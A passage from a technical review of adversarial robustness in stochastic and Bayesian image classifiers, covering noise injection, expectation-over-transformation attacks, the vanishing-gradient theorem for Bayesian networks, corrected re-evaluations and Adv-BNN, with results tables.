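Here f(x) is the vector of activations, W and b are the weights and biases of the last layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The noise gives a class's score a variance of wᵀΣw, where w is the row of W for that class. Suppose there are two activations and w = (2, 0). Noise with a variance of 1 in only the first activation gives the score a variance of 4. The same noise in only the second activation has no effect on the score, and splitting the variance equally between the two activations gives the score a variance of 2.

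The training loss is the usual classification loss minus a term that measures how well the weight vectors align with the noise covariance. Subtracting this term rewards noise in directions that affect the class scores and keeps the noise from shrinking to zero. In parametric noise injection, adversarial training prevents this shrinkage.

### Expectation over transformation

Attacking a noisy network with ordinary PGD is inefficient because each step follows the gradient for a single draw of the noise. Suppose the gradient for one pixel has the correct sign in only 55% of draws. PGD uses only the sign, so most of its steps on that pixel cancel out. If the noise in the gradient is Gaussian, averaging over 25 draws raises the share of correct signs to about 74%, and averaging over 100 raises it to about 90%.

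This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT). In its common form, each attack step uses

(1/T) Σ ∇ L(f(x, θ(t)), y)

with T new draws of the noise and the gradient taken with respect to x. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues showed that it made many random defences ineffective.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, applied EOT to parametric noise injection on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 of the classes and fine-tuned a transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000. The attacks used ten PGD steps and five restarts, with 25 draws per step for ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S. The table shows the results for weight noise with one coefficient per layer.

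| Network and L∞ limit | Clean, no noise | Clean, with noise | PGD, no noise | PGD, with noise | PGD with EOT, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 82.9% | 83.2% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 78.1% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 71.6% | 73.5% | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 65.0% | 68.8% | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under ordinary PGD, noise seems to increase robustness by up to ten points. Under EOT, it reduces robustness in all four rows and in the twelve other versions that Popovic and colleagues tested. The comparison is fair to the noisy networks because EOT's averaging would not change the gradients of a network without noise.

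Noise also raised clean accuracy in every case. Together, the two effects resemble those of weaker adversarial training, as one would expect if the noise had also disrupted the attack during training.

The five symptoms did not reveal the problem because the noise only weakened PGD. PGD still worked better with many steps than with one, and black-box attacks were even weaker than PGD. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to such checks, but warn that even this may not catch every case. They name weight-covariance alignment among the other defences that used the same five symptoms to rule out masking.

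Three years earlier, Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, found the same effect in a network that draws its weights from learned Gaussian distributions. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, averaging the gradients lowered the network's accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3% at an L∞ limit of 0.035. An adversarially trained network with fixed weights had an accuracy of 30.6%.

### Average loss and the loss of the average

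Both attacks raise the average loss over the draws. If the network averages its probabilities before choosing a label, the attack should instead raise the loss of the averaged prediction.

Suppose the true class has probability 0.9 under one random draw and 0.1 under another. The attacker can choose between two perturbations, one that lowers the 0.1 to 0.01 and one that lowers the 0.9 to 0.6.

| Probabilities of the true class | Average loss | Averaged probability | Loss of the averaged prediction |
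|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.455 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

The first perturbation nearly doubles the average loss but barely affects the averaged probability. The second lowers that probability much more, yet an attack on the average loss would select the first. This attack focuses on draws that are already wrong, because the gradient of −log p is −∇p/p. At the starting point, the draw with probability 0.1 has nine times the weight of the draw with probability 0.9, whereas the loss of the averaged prediction weights them equally.

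Jensen's inequality justifies the training of the random self-ensemble because lowering an upper bound on the loss gives the defender a guarantee. The inequality does not help an attacker, who may raise the upper bound and leave the loss itself almost unchanged.

The choice also matters for a network that predicts from one draw at a time. A draw that gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 probably predicts the wrong label already, so lowering that probability to 0.01 doesn't help the attack.

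Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that the two objectives have the same gradient for some losses, such as the margin between the true class and one fixed wrong class, which is linear in the outputs. For cross-entropy, the results of Popovic and colleagues and of Zimmermann may still overstate the robustness of the noisy networks.

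### How many draws the attacker and the network need

Däubener and Fischer analyse what happens when the attack and the prediction use different draws. They start with class scores that are linear in the input. Let m be the lead of the true class over a wrong class, and let g be the gradient direction that closes this lead fastest, both for the draws used in the prediction. A perturbation δ at an angle a to g changes the lead to

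m − ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos a

The true class stays ahead as long as this is positive. If cos a is positive, the perturbation must therefore have length at least m/(‖g‖ cos a) to succeed. With m = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, a perfectly aligned perturbation succeeds at length 0.5, while one with cos a = 0.25 needs length 2. If cos a is zero or negative, no length is enough.

The number of draws matters. For example, suppose each draw gives g = (1, 1) or g = (1, −1) with equal probability.

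- **An attacker who uses one draw** might move along (1, 1). Each unit of length closes the lead by 1.41 if the prediction uses the same draw and by 0 if it uses the other, so the average is 0.71.
- **An attacker who averages both draws** moves along (1, 0). This closes the lead by 1 per unit whichever draw the prediction uses.

Using more draws to compute the attack makes it stronger because its direction becomes more accurate, but the number of draws in the prediction makes no difference on average. With one draw in the prediction, g has length 1.41 and is at 45° to the averaged attack, so the lead shrinks by 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. With both draws averaged, g is (1, 0), which has length 1 and points in the direction of the attack, so the lead again shrinks by 1. Däubener and Fischer prove more generally that, for linear scores, the expected value of ‖g‖ cos a does not depend on the number of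 draws in the prediction.

They also conclude that an attacker can never fully overcome the randomness by sampling more, because the angle stays above zero as long as the prediction is random. In the example, however, the 45° angle does not weaken the attack on average, because the longer gradient compensates for it. The remaining angle is therefore not evidence that a noisy network is more robust than its averaged version.

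Real networks are not linear, so Däubener and Fischer also derive a condition for smooth networks by adding a curvature term. This condition is safe but very conservative, so the share of images that meet it quickly approaches zero as perturbations grow. The linear condition predicts measured accuracy well for small perturbations.

Their experiments largely confirm the analysis. The table shows three kinds of network, with noise on the input, noise in the weights, and dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero. The first two classify clothing images from FashionMNIST, and the third classifies images from CIFAR-10. Each attack was a single L2 gradient step, computed with 100 draws. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

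| Draws per prediction | Input noise | Random weights | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% / 40.6% | 79.2% / 44.7% | 92.7% / 47.2% |
| 5 | 87.5% / 40.6% | 84.3% / 47.1% | 93.5% / 47.0% |
| 10 | 87.9% / 39.9% | 85.0% / 47.2% | 93.6% / 47.0% |
| 100 | 88.3% / 39.7% | 85.7% / 48.0% | 93.7% / 47.0% |

More draws noticeably improve accuracy under attack only for the network with random weights, and they improve its clean accuracy even more. Ten draws are usually enough.

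The number of draws in the attack matters more. Däubener and Fischer made the last layer of an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network random. Its accuracy under attack fell from 48.0% with one draw per gradient to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten, while the average cosine rose from 0.20 to 0.27. Accuracy was still falling at ten draws, so an evaluator should add draws until it levels off. A many-step attack needs fewer draws per step because it samples new noise at each step.

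Däubener and Fischer also found that networks with more variable predictions were more robust. CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack was 47.0% with a dropout rate of 0.6 and 42.8% with a rate of 0.3. They attribute this partly to more variable gradients, but the average gradient was also shorter at the higher rate, which would help even a network without randomness. They cite the work on parametric noise injection and weight-covariance alignment as evidence that noisy networks keep an advantage under stronger attacks. The EOT results of Popovic and colleagues contradict this for parametric noise injection.

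### Computing the output distribution without sampling

Sampling would be unnecessary if one could calculate how input noise spreads through the network. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (Petersen, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) approximates this calculation for Gaussian and Cauchy noise. Both distributions are stable, meaning that sums of such variables have a distribution of the same type.

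1. Describe the noisy input by its mean μ, which is the image itself, and its covariance matrix Σ.
2. In a linear layer with weights A and biases b, the mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a ReLU, keep the mean and the variance if the mean is positive, and otherwise set both to zero.

Petersen and colleagues prove that step 3 gives the best Gaussian approximation for a single ReLU, measured by total variation distance. For the whole network, the mean is the network's ordinary output and the covariance is JΣJᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the input.

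For each wrong class, the training loss uses the probability that the true class has the higher noisy score. If the true class leads by 2 on average and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1, that probability is 0.977. With a standard deviation of 2, it falls to 0.841.

With independent input noise of standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the difference is σ times the L2 norm of the gradient gap. The loss therefore rewards a large logit gap relative to the gradient gap. This was not enough to make networks robust when Jin and colleagues used entropy maximisation alone.

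Petersen and colleagues took some precautions against misleading gradients. They attacked both the usual cross-entropy and their own loss, reported the more damaging attack, and counted an attack as successful whenever the gradient was zero for any pixel. On MNIST with an L∞ limit of 16/255, the best version of their method had a robust accuracy of 85%, compared with 14% for normal training. They acknowledged that the method is less robust than adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues measured 93% for adversarial training on MNIST at a limit of 0.3, which is almost five times as large.

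The full method is also slow, taking 251 seconds per epoch with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 10 seconds for normal training. Ignoring the correlations between units cuts the time to 29 seconds, but the resulting networks resisted the attack only when training assumed fairly large input noise.

*May the Noise be with you* (2023) describes a similar approach that adds Gaussian noise to the first layer, approximates its effect on the loss with a formula and learns the variance of the noise. The paper claims robustness similar to adversarial training without using adversarial examples. An attacker can use the same formula to compute gradients for a noisy network without sampling.

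### Can a random classifier beat a deterministic one?

Even if noise gives no protection in these tests, some other random classifier might be more robust than any deterministic one. Suppose that for every image, each of two networks can be fooled by a permitted perturbation, but no permitted perturbation fools both. Each network alone has a robust error of 100%. If the system picks one of them at random after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, the robust error is 50%.

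Randomness helps here, but a deterministic classifier that combines the two networks can do at least as well. For two classes, let q(x) be the probability that the random classifier assigns x to class 1. On an image of class 1, the best attack lowers q as far as possible, to some value q*, so the error is 1 − q*. Consider a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" whenever q(x) is above a threshold t. An attacker can fool it on this image exactly when q* is at most t. If t is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1 − q*, which is also the error of the random classifier. The same reasoning works for class 0. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers therefore have the same robust error as the random one, so at least one threshold does no worse.

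If 70% of the example's images are in class 1, a classifier with a threshold of 0.4 outputs class 1 whenever either network does. An attacker can no longer fool this classifier on images of class 1 but always succeeds on images of class 0, so the robust error is 30% instead of 50%. If the classes are equally common, some thresholds match the random choice but none beats it.

Random choice can thus improve on a fixed set of networks, but it cannot outperform every deterministic classifier built from the same networks. The argument requires the exact value of q, and estimating q for a noisy network takes many draws. It also assumes that the attacker always finds the best perturbation, whereas in practice noise may still make the search require more computation.

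Rafael Pinot and colleagues proved in 2019 that adding noise from a broad family of distributions guarantees robustness within a certain L2 radius. This guarantee generalises earlier certificates for randomised smoothing, but it does not by itself show that a random classifier is better than a deterministic one. Averaging over many draws also removes the advantage in the two-network example, because the label then hardly varies and an attacker can predict it by sampling the same noise.

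## Bayesian neural networks with and without adversarial training

In most stochastic networks, the designer chooses the distribution of the noise or lets training tune it. A Bayesian neural network instead has a distribution over its weights, derived from a prior assumption and the training data. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that averaging over this distribution protects a network from gradient-based attacks even without adversarial training. Their theorem concerns an idealised limit, and their experiments contained errors. When Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, one network's accuracy under attack on MNIST fell from 97.0% to 2.19%. Bayesian networks trained on adversarial examples are more robust, but the best-documented of them has no clear advantage over ordinary adversarial training.

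### A distribution over weights

Bayesian inference starts with a prior p(w), which spreads probability over all settings w of the weights before training. The prior is usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

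A Bayesian neural network classifies an input by averaging the class probabilities over the posterior distribution of its weights. Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, which are equally likely under the prior, and the training labels are twice as probable under A as under B. The posterior probabilities are then 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If A gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, the averaged probability is 0.7. Ordinary training keeps a single setting, roughly the one where the posterior is highest.

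A real network has far too many possible weight settings to average over exactly, so researchers approximate the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle in a landscape that is lower where the posterior is higher. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its path for several gradient steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point. The accepted points approach exact samples from the posterior as the number of rounds grows, so HMC is considered the gold standard. But it is slow, and rarely practical for networks with more than a few hundred thousand weights.

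Variational inference is cheaper. It picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The search relies on an identity:

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO(q) = 𝔼[ Σ log p(y | x, w) ] − KL(q ‖ p(w)), with w drawn from q

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) reduces the KL divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount.

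In the most common version, q gives each weight its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which doubles the number of parameters. The KL term stops the noise from shrinking to zero. With a standard Gaussian prior, a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 contributes 1.93 to the KL term, and reducing σ to 0.01 raises this to 4.23. The main drawback is that independent Gaussians cannot represent correlations between weights, which are probably strong within a convolution filter.

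Monte Carlo dropout is an even simpler method that keeps dropout on at test time and treats each random pattern of switched-off units as one draw from an approximate posterior. Function-space variational inference, a more recent method, compares the functions that the networks compute instead of their weights, and tends to give better uncertainty estimates.

### The vanishing-gradient theorem

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but most settings of those pixels look like static. Real images form a much thinner set, called the data manifold. Carbone and colleagues base their theorem on the shape of this set.

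1. With unlimited data and enough weights, training reduces the loss to zero on the whole manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so its gradient has no component in those directions.
2. Any gradient that remains is at right angles to the manifold. A fully trained network can therefore be vulnerable at an image only if the manifold has fewer dimensions there than the input space.
3. For every such network with gradient v at an image, another network gives the same outputs on the manifold but has gradient −v. One can construct it by adding a function that is zero on the manifold and slopes the other way just off it.
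4. Both networks explain the data equally well. If the prior does not favour either of them, they have equal weight in the posterior and their gradients cancel.

Carbone and colleagues conclude that gradient-based attacks on the averaged prediction must fail in this limit, even if they succeed against every network drawn from the posterior.

The last step needs more than the existence of an opposite for each network. If many networks had the same opposite, for example, the gradients on one side would outweigh those on the other. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cancellation as a conjecture in the earlier paper and prove it under stricter conditions:

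- the network is infinitely wide, so that with Gaussian priors on the weights it becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian
- the network has zero loss on the data manifold
- the data manifold is a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin

A pixel that is black in every training image shows how the cancellation works. The weights attached to this pixel never affect the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior, and positive and negative values are equally likely. Suppose two networks each choose between two classes. When an attacker raises the pixel's brightness to t, the true class's logit minus the other class's logit is 4 + 20t in network A and 4 − 20t in network B. At t = 0.3, network B gives the true class a probability of only 0.12, but network A gives it almost 1, so the average is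 0.56 and the prediction is still correct. At t = 0, the gradients of the two networks' losses with respect to t cancel exactly.

For a fully connected network whose prior treats all input directions alike, a symmetry argument extends this to any linear subspace. Reflecting the first-layer weights in the subspace gives a network with the same outputs for all inputs in the subspace, the same prior probability, and the opposite gradient at right angles to the subspace. These opposite gradients therefore cancel when averaged over the posterior. This part of the result requires the data to lie in a linear subspace, but it does not require infinite width or infinite data.

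Real images are unlikely to fill a linear subspace. If the digits did, a blend of a 2 and a 7 would be as typical an image as either of them. The training images do lie in the subspace where the always-black pixels are zero, but they fill only a small part of it. An attacker can leave those pixels alone and change the others, for which no such mirror exists.

### From zero gradients to robustness

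Even where the theorem holds, it covers only the gradient at points on the data manifold. PGD usually starts from a random perturbation and takes nearly all its steps off the manifold. In the example with two networks, the gradient of the average loss is zero at t = 0 but about 1.2 at t = 0.1, because network B is less certain there and has a much steeper loss. The attack then has a clear direction to follow. It fails here only because the averaged prediction stays correct, which the theorem does not guarantee.

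A zero gradient at the clean image is also weak evidence of robustness. The usual losses cannot fall below zero, so a smooth loss has zero gradient wherever it equals zero. This holds for a single ordinary network as well as a Bayesian average. A network that fits its training images perfectly has zero loss gradient at those images, but may still have adversarial examples very close to them.

The theorem assumes the true posterior, a uniform prior and unlimited data, but Carbone and colleagues expect some protection to remain in practice. They suggest that high accuracy may be a good sign of robustness in Bayesian networks. On half moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, they found that the average gradient shrank as they added hidden units and training points. They predict that bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different resample of the data, will not help,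 because it makes the networks differ along the manifold rather than at right angles to it.

The main experiments used MNIST and FashionMNIST, with one Bayesian network trained using HMC, which had about 1.8 million weights, and another trained using variational inference. In both cases, the gradients of individual sampled networks were far from zero, but their average shrank as more samples were included. A smaller average does not by itself make an attack harder, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. They work as well with a small average as with a large one unless it is exactly zero or too noisy to estimate.

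Bortolussi and colleagues also report that Bayesian networks were substantially more robust than ordinary ones to gradient-free attacks. The theorem cannot explain this, because such attacks do not depend on whether the gradient vanishes.

### The re-examination

Feng and colleagues inspected the public code for both papers and found three problems.

- The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of using the loss of the averaged prediction, which usually makes it weaker.
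- The code applied the softmax function twice. A Bayesian network already outputs probabilities, but the attack treated them as class scores. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the loss can only vary between 1.46 for a certain right answer and 2.46 for a certain wrong one.
- The class scores were so large that many gradients became exactly zero. If one class leads by 20, the other has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds 1 minus this number to 1, and the gradient disappears.

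To correct the last problem, they divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the perturbed images on the original network. An image that fools the network in this test is a genuine adversarial example, regardless of how the attacker found it. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ limit of 0.3.

| Inference method | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
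|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The HMC network's reported accuracy was higher under PGD than under the much weaker FGSM, and higher than the clean accuracy that Feng and colleagues measured. A sound attack cannot raise accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Part of the difference may come from using different test images, but the pattern suggests that the PGD attack was barely working.

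Feng and colleagues also trained new networks with four inference methods and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. They drew ten networks from the posterior for each step of the attack and 100 for each prediction. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255.

| Inference method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
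|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2% | 0.6% | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3% | 0.6% | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| None (ordinary network) | 99.3% | 1.1% | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

The FGSM column may explain why the idea of inherent robustness was persuasive. Under this single-step attack, the function-space network seems almost 20 points more robust than the ordinary one, but under PGD the two are nearly equal. Feng and colleagues also found no clear advantage at smaller perturbation limits, where robustness depended heavily on the random seed and training settings. In 2021, Arno Blaas had likewise found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one.

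Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains anything about real networks, but not the theorem itself. A defender of the theorem could still object that their networks were not close enough to the ideal. HMC should come closest, but they ran it on only 10,000 training images and kept 100 samples. Each sample came from 20 steps of size 0.001. With the usual random momentum, those steps move a weight by roughly 0.02 in total, so the samples may have been too similar to represent the full posterior. They acknowledge that the robustness of larger HMC networks remains an open question. The objection does not make the original results valid, though, because the drop to 2.19% came from correcting the attack in the original experiment.

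### Detecting attacked and unfamiliar images

A Bayesian network that misclassifies adversarial examples might still be useful if it were uncertain about them. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers, rejected those the network was most uncertain about, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies all clean images correctly and all attacked ones wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects every clean image first scores 12.5%.

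The PGD+ attack, designed for this test, uses 40 steps to try to change the predicted label and then another 40 to try to lower the entropy, while keeping the image within the allowed distance from the original. The second stage does not need the true label.

In a separate test, half the images came from a different dataset, FashionMNIST for networks trained on MNIST and SVHN for networks trained on CIFAR-10. A good detector should reject these images. The attack changed only these images, to make the network more certain about them. The last two columns of the table show the results.

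| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, no attack | Unfamiliar images, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, variational, weights | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, variational, functions | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10, variational, functions | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 15.2% |

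Most of these detectors do much worse than random rejection under PGD, even though that attack is designed only to change the label. PGD moves images so far past the decision boundary that the network is more certain of its wrong answers on them than of its right answers on clean images. FGSM images stay closer to the boundary and the network is more uncertain about them, so detection would have appeared to work in a study that used only FGSM.

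Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, which is too strong for HMC on MNIST. HMC scores 60.2% there under PGD+, so its uncertainty still gives some information about which images an attacker has changed. This is not true on FashionMNIST, where HMC scores 41.3%, or for unfamiliar images. Under PGD and PGD+, HMC still does better on both datasets than the approximations that need less computation, so a more accurate posterior may improve detection even though it does not improve accuracy.

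They also rechecked a 2018 study by Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal, which reported that epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout helps to detect adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. Besides the double softmax, the code normalised clean, attacked and noisy images in separate batches, each by its own statistics, which could reveal which group an image belonged to. It also clipped noisy images to the range 0 to 1 although their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, which made them all look nearly alike. With these errors corrected, the uncertainty detected attacks no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

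Another defence, published by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues in 2021, adds a penalty during Bayesian training to limit the effect of perturbations. The attack used to evaluate it targeted one randomly drawn network instead of the average, and its step size was thousands of times larger than the perturbation limit. With these errors fixed, accuracy on MNIST at a limit of 0.3 fell from 3.6% to 0.04%.

### Adv-BNN

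Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) had already found in *ADV-BNN* that a Bayesian network alone offers no defence. Adversarial examples also transferred easily between Bayesian and undefended networks, causing about 85% as much accuracy loss as a direct attack. The paper's method, Adv-BNN, therefore combines variational inference with adversarial training. Unlike the random self-ensemble, which Liu co-developed earlier, it learns a separate mean and noise level for every weight.

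The training objective is the ELBO with an attack inside it:

max over q of [ Σ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 𝔼[log p(y | x + δ, w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) ]

For each batch, training proceeds as follows.

1. Run PGD on the images, drawing new weights at every step, so that the perturbation works against many networks from q.
2. Draw one more set of weights, w = μ + σ · η, where η is standard Gaussian noise.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the perturbed images and add the KL term, divided by the number of training images and multiplied by a factor α between 0 and 1.
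4. Update μ and σ by gradient descent.

The factor α weakens the pull towards the prior, which would otherwise be too strong for a large network or a small dataset. At test time, averaging over 10 to 20 draws is enough.

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BNN with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and a 143-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ limit of 0.035 is about nine brightness steps, slightly more than the usual eight.

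| Dataset and L∞ limit | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, Adv-BNN | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.035 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.07 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| STL-10, 0.035 | 63.2% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| STL-10, 0.07 | 63.2% | 59.9% | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143, 0.01 | 48.7% | 47.3% | 23.0% | 39.3% |
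| ImageNet-143, 0.02 | 48.7% | 47.3% | 7.5% | 24.6% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training keeps the loss from changing quickly around the training images but not around new ones, and that random weights help extend this effect to new images. When they raised the number of PGD steps to 1,000, accuracy fell almost no further.

Running the attack for more steps was not a sufficient check, because each step followed the gradient of a single draw of the weights. Liu and colleagues expected the errors to average out over many steps, but steps based on single draws partly cancel out and weaken the attack, as they do with parametric noise injection.

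### Adv-BNN under averaged gradients

Zimmermann repeated the STL-10 experiment with the published networks, averaging the gradient over several draws at each of the attack's 150 steps. He also tuned the settings of the ordinary adversarially trained network and trained a new Adv-BNN with the gradient-averaging attack.

| Network | Clean | 0.035, one draw per step | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw per step | 0.07, averaged |
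|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, retrained with averaging | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The original lead of 10.2 points at a limit of 0.035 disappeared because the stronger attack lowered Adv-BNN's accuracy by 7.3 points and better tuning raised the baseline by 3.2 points. Retraining with the averaged attack puts the Bayesian network 0.6 points ahead, which Zimmermann considers too small to be significant. Chance alone could produce a difference this small even if he used all 8,000 test images. At 0.07 the retrained network leads by 2.6 points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of test images but could still come from the training settings.

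Retuning raised the baseline's robustness by 3.2 points but lowered its clean accuracy by more than nine. The original Adv-BNN is about as robust as the retuned baseline and six points more accurate on clean images. Interpolating between the original and retuned baselines suggests that ordinary adversarial training with Adv-BNN's clean accuracy would reach a robust accuracy of 28.5% at the smaller limit and 8.3% at the larger one, compared with 30.3% and 8.6% for Adv-BNN. Adv-BNN may therefore have a small advantage, but two baseline networks are too few to establish it.

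Zimmermann tested only STL-10, because of problems with the published code for the other datasets, so he did not check the larger gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143. He also averaged the gradients of individual losses, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

### Why adversarial training changes the posterior

Feng and colleagues also object that Adv-BNN is no longer Bayesian inference. The identity behind variational inference assumes fixed training data. Adv-BNN replaces the data with adversarial examples that change whenever q changes, so there is no fixed dataset whose posterior q could approximate.

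Liu and colleagues describe their objective as a looser lower bound on log p(D), which is correct for α = 1. The gap between the bound and log p(D) now has two parts:

log p(D) = objective(q) + KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) + (loss added by the attack)

Without the attack term, raising the objective can only bring q closer to the posterior, but with the term, training can also raise the objective by making the network harder to attack, even if this moves q further from the posterior. Adversarial training is meant to make the network harder to attack, so the objection does not count against the network's robustness. It does matter for the uncertainty estimates, because the spread of the weights no longer reflects only how well the original data determine them.

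Bao Gia Doan and colleagues published another method in 2022. They had noticed that direct adversarial training of a Bayesian network can make the approximate posterior collapse. A network's posterior usually has many separate peaks, each containing networks that fit the data in a different way. If the approximation covers only one peak, its samples are nearly identical, and averaging them adds little. As a more principled way to train, Doan and colleagues proposed adding an "information gain" term to the objective. As in Adv-BNN, the network trains on adversarial examples in place of the original data. Feng and colleagues again object that such methods are evaluated only on accuracy under attack, without testing whether the uncertainty estimates withstand one.

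### An attacker with a probability distribution

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, try to make adversarial training properly Bayesian by adding the attacker to the model instead of changing the data. A probability distribution p(x′ | x, w), which they call a channel, describes how an attacker might change an image x into x′. The altered image is a latent variable: the model includes it, but the user never observes it.

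In their version for training, each label y depends on the altered image instead of the clean one. The probability of the label is then an average over possible attacks:

p(y | x, w) = 𝔼[ p(y | x′, w) ], with x′ drawn from p(x′ | x, w)

The training data stay fixed and only the likelihood changes, so the posterior is well defined. Ordinary adversarial training is a limiting case in which the channel always returns the worst permitted perturbation, the prior is uniform, and a single best setting of the weights replaces the posterior.

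Arce and colleagues prove that an earlier method, Bayesian adversarial learning (Nanyang Ye and Zhanxing Zhu, 2018), does not have this property. Its sampler alternates between drawing weights with probability proportional to exp(−L) times the prior and drawing perturbed data with probability proportional to exp(+L) times a penalty for large changes, where L is the loss. If both rules came from one joint distribution, the rule for the weights would require that distribution to contain the factor exp(−L). The rule for the data would then require an extra factor of exp(2L) that does not depend on the weights, but L does depend on them. The sampler therefore has no valid posterior to converge to.

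In the theory, the channel depends on the image and the weights but not on the label, whereas the attacks in the experiments use the true label. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. If the label is "cat", the attack lowers the probability of "cat" to 0.3, and if the label is "dog", it lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.2. These two likelihoods add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so they don't form a probability distribution over the labels. The posterior is exactly Bayesian only for channels that ignore the label, such as random noise or an attack on the network's own prediction.

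The average inside the logarithm is also difficult to optimise, so Arce and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to replace the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms, which gives a lower bound on the ELBO. Each training step therefore draws weights and an attack, computes the usual loss on the attacked image and adds the KL term. This is close to Adv-BNN, but uses a random attack instead of the worst one.

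The framework also has a test-time version, which makes the more realistic assumption that the label depends on the clean image and infers what that image might have been. In the simplest form, the classifier averages its predictions over stored training images, weighting each by the probability that an attacker would have turned it into the observed input. Even with only 100 stored images and five draws of the weights, this took about 2.5 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the ordinary Bayesian network.

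All the image experiments used MNIST. The table shows accuracy under L2 perturbations of up to 2. The "one step" attack takes a single gradient step and the "PGD" attack takes 50.

| Training | Clean | One step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 32% | 6% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 87% | 44% | 14% |
| One-step attack plus Gaussian noise | 96% | 81% | 67% |
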